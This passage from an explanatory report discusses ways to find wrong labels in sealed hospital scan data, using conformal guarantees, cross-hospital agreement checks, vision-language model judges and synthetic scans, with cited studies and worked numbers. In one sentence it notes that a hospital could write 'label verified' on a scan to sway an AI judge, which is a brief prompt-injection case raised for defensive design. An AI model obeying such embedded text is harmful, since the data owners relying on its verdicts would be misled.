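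The guarantee therefore doesn't bound precision, and with 500 wrong labels it limits recall to 38%. Its advantage is that it depends little on the noise rate, which the hospitals don't know. At 10% noise, the detector would flag 179 records instead of 189. Li, Xiong and Hooi also give a guarantee about missed errors, but their formula replaces every score of 0.5 or less with zero, so a wrong label satisfies the inequality even if the detector rates it as entirely correct.

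The calibration labels can be wrong too, which can break the bound or make the selection much too strict. In *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, Yu, Wei and Jing (2026) randomly replaced 5–15% of the calibration labels and found that an existing method stayed within its target but selected far fewer correct predictions. When they selected records by a numerical value instead, calibration values that were too high on average pushed the share of false selections above the target. Their own method corrects for the noise but needs a model of how the labels went wrong.

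*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2024) describes a similar problem in methods that predict a set of possible classes for each record. Wrong calibration labels can make the set contain the true class more or less often than the method's stated rate.

| Method | What it limits | Does it look for wrong recorded labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Labeling | Expected share of errors among accepted machine labels | No |
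| GraphCleaner | Chance that a right label gets a flag | Yes |
| Yu, Wei and Jing | Expected share of errors among selected predictions | No, but it allows for them in the calibration set |
| Sesia and colleagues | Chance that a predicted set of classes omits the true one | No, but it allows for them in the calibration set |

A few mistakes among the verified scans would probably make the program flag too few of the hospitals' scans, but its flags would be no less reliable. If 5 of the 999 verified scans had wrong labels and very high suspicion scores, a sealed scan that scored below those 5 would have a p-value of at least 0.006, even if it scored higher than the other 994.

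### Second diagnoses of the same lesion

The program can check the flags using the 600 patients whose lesions all three hospitals scanned. Among these patients' flagged labels from Hospital A, it can count how often Hospitals B and C both recorded the other class.

Suppose the detector flags 30 of Hospital A's labels in this group, and both other hospitals disagree with 18 of them. If Hospitals B and C are each right 95% of the time and err independently, they will both contradict a wrong label with probability 0.95², or 0.9025, and a right label with probability 0.05², or 0.0025. The same formula used for the noise rate then gives a precision of (0.60 − 0.0025)/(0.9025 − 0.0025), or 66%. With only 30 flags, the true precision could be anywhere from about 45% to 86%.

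The program has to keep all scans of the same patient in the same fold. Otherwise, the model used to check Hospital A's label will have trained on Hospital B's scan of the same lesion, labeled with Hospital B's diagnosis, and the flags will therefore tend to agree with Hospital B.

The independence conditions for repeated labels also apply here, so the check fails when all three hospitals make the same mistake. It covers only patients who appear more than once. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, comparing repeated reports of the same material caught 58% of the planted errors with a precision of 0.98, but its success depended on the number of reports, and values that appeared only once or twice needed other checks.

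### A model in place of the reviewer

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, could judge the label on each flagged scan inside the enclave. The program would then release only the number of labels the model rejected. Recent studies comparing such judgments with people's have found that agreement varies greatly with the kind of record.

Guo used two commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted an image as mislabeled only if both flagged it. He compared their outputs with human relabeling or, for ImageNet-A, with one person's labels. Like ImageNet-Hard, ImageNet-A is a set of photos chosen because a classifier failed on them.

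| Images | Wrong according to people | Judges' precision | Judges' recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet images | 11% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Images that eight classifiers all got wrong | 51% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet images chosen by ImageNet-Hard's rule | 49% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet images in the released ImageNet-Hard | 32% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | – | 0.07 |

The images in the second and third rows are the closest to a list of flags, and on them the models did about as well as another group of people. Across both rows combined, the models had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.68. When Guo scored an older human relabeling against the newer one in the same way, its precision was 0.68 and its recall was 0.81.

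The last row shows that the noise-rate correction can fail badly. The judges called 4.0% of the ImageNet-A images mislabeled. On random ImageNet images, they had caught 47% of the wrong labels and wrongly rejected about 2.7% of the right ones, so the formula gives (4.0 − 2.7)/(47 − 2.7), or 2.9%. With error rates from other sets of ImageNet images, Guo got results between 0% and 3%. But the human annotator found that 14 of the labels, or 10%, were wrong, and the judges had caught only one of them. The hospitals would make the same mistake if they measured a model's error rates on public scans and applied them to their own.

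*AutoVDC* (2025) tested vision-language models on driving images and found that, without extra training, they were good at spotting objects labeled with the wrong class, but they needed further training to detect boxes drawn in the wrong place. Hospital labels are classes, but medical scans look much less like everyday photos than street scenes do, so a model for them would probably need training too.

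*SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of language models to check machine-made labels for products in an online store. Of 12,726 labels, 946 were wrong, and the panel corrected 786 of them. But accuracy rose only from 92.6% to 95.0%, which implies that the panel also replaced about 480 correct labels with wrong ones. Its unanimous verdicts, which covered 36% of the products, were always right. When less than half of the panel agreed, its verdict was right only 65% of the time. A program with no human reviewer could therefore change a label only when the panel is unanimous.

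The original accuracy figure was also too high, because the researchers assumed a label was correct whenever the panel agreed with it. A separate check found errors in 2.4% of those cases, which lowered the estimate from 92.6% to 90.5%. The study also found that models from the same family tend to agree, so a panel of closely related models adds less than an equally large panel of unrelated ones.

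A model used to check the flags may likewise share the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector flags 600 labels, of which 400 are wrong and 200 are correct, and many of the correct ones are for malignant tumors that look like cysts. In tests on ordinary scans, the model rejects 90% of wrong labels and 10% of correct ones. But it also mistakes the unusual tumors for cysts, so it rejects 60% of the 200 correct labels. It then confirms 360 + 120 of the flags, or 80%. Correcting for its usual error rates gives a precision of (0.80 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 88%, but the true precision is 400/600, or 67%.

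A model is more useful if it has information that the detector lacks. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) applies language models to a large collection of chest CT scans whose labels software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Such labels can be wrong because the software misread a negation ("no sign of a nodule") or an uncertain phrase. A language model can find these errors by rereading the report. If the hospitals included their reports in the sealed data, the program could find such errors without relying on the scan's appearance, though it would still miss every case in which the radiologist was wrong.

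The judges in Guo's study normally run on their developers' servers. To run a judge inside the enclave, the hospitals would need a model whose weights they can load there, or a developer willing to supply its weights under seal. The attestation should cover the weights and the exact instructions to the model, since a small change in wording could change the verdicts. The program should also restrict the model to a fixed set of answers, because a free-text explanation could describe a patient. Because these models can read text in images, Hospital C could try to influence the verdict by writing "label verified" in the corner of a scan.

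In other projects, models help human reviewers instead of replacing them. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses a language model to point reviewers to the items most likely to be wrong in two logic datasets, where about 42% of the items had errors. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) combines predicted corrections with expert review and gives statistical guarantees for the result. Those guarantees depend on the experts' answers, so they aren't available when no one may inspect the records.

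### Artificial examples that people may inspect

People can also look at artificial records that resemble the private ones. Augenstein and colleagues proposed this in 2019 for data that stay on users' phones. They used differential privacy to train generative models, which produce new examples similar to their training data. In one simulation, a software bug inverted the brightness of some users' handwriting images. The researchers trained one generator on data from users for whom a classifier worked well and another on data from users for whom it worked badly. The bug was visible in the second generator's images.

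The hospitals could use the same comparison on flagged and unflagged scans. If the artificial scans based on the flagged group were all coarse, a developer would suspect the scanner before the labels. But 600 flagged scans is a very small number for training a generator, and differential privacy would degrade the result further.

This approach is better at revealing a problem that affects a whole group than a few scattered errors. Suppose Hospital C labels all its malignant scans benign, and half of its scans are malignant. A generator trained on its "benign" scans would produce malignant-looking lesions about half the time, and a radiologist could notice this without seeing any patient's scan. If only 1% of the labels were wrong, about one artificial scan in a hundred would look malignant, and the radiologist could not tell whether the cause was a wrong label, an unusual benign lesion or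 a flaw in the generator.

More recent work also scores detectors automatically on artificial data, such as artificial literature with planted errors. The hospitals could test their whole procedure on artificial scans, including removing flagged records and training the final model. But they would need to know each artificial scan's true class, and a generator trained on the hospitals' own labels would reproduce the errors in those labels. If 5% of the scans labeled malignant are really benign, about 5% of the artificial "malignant" scans will look benign too, and the hospitals will wrongly count any flag on them as a false alarm.
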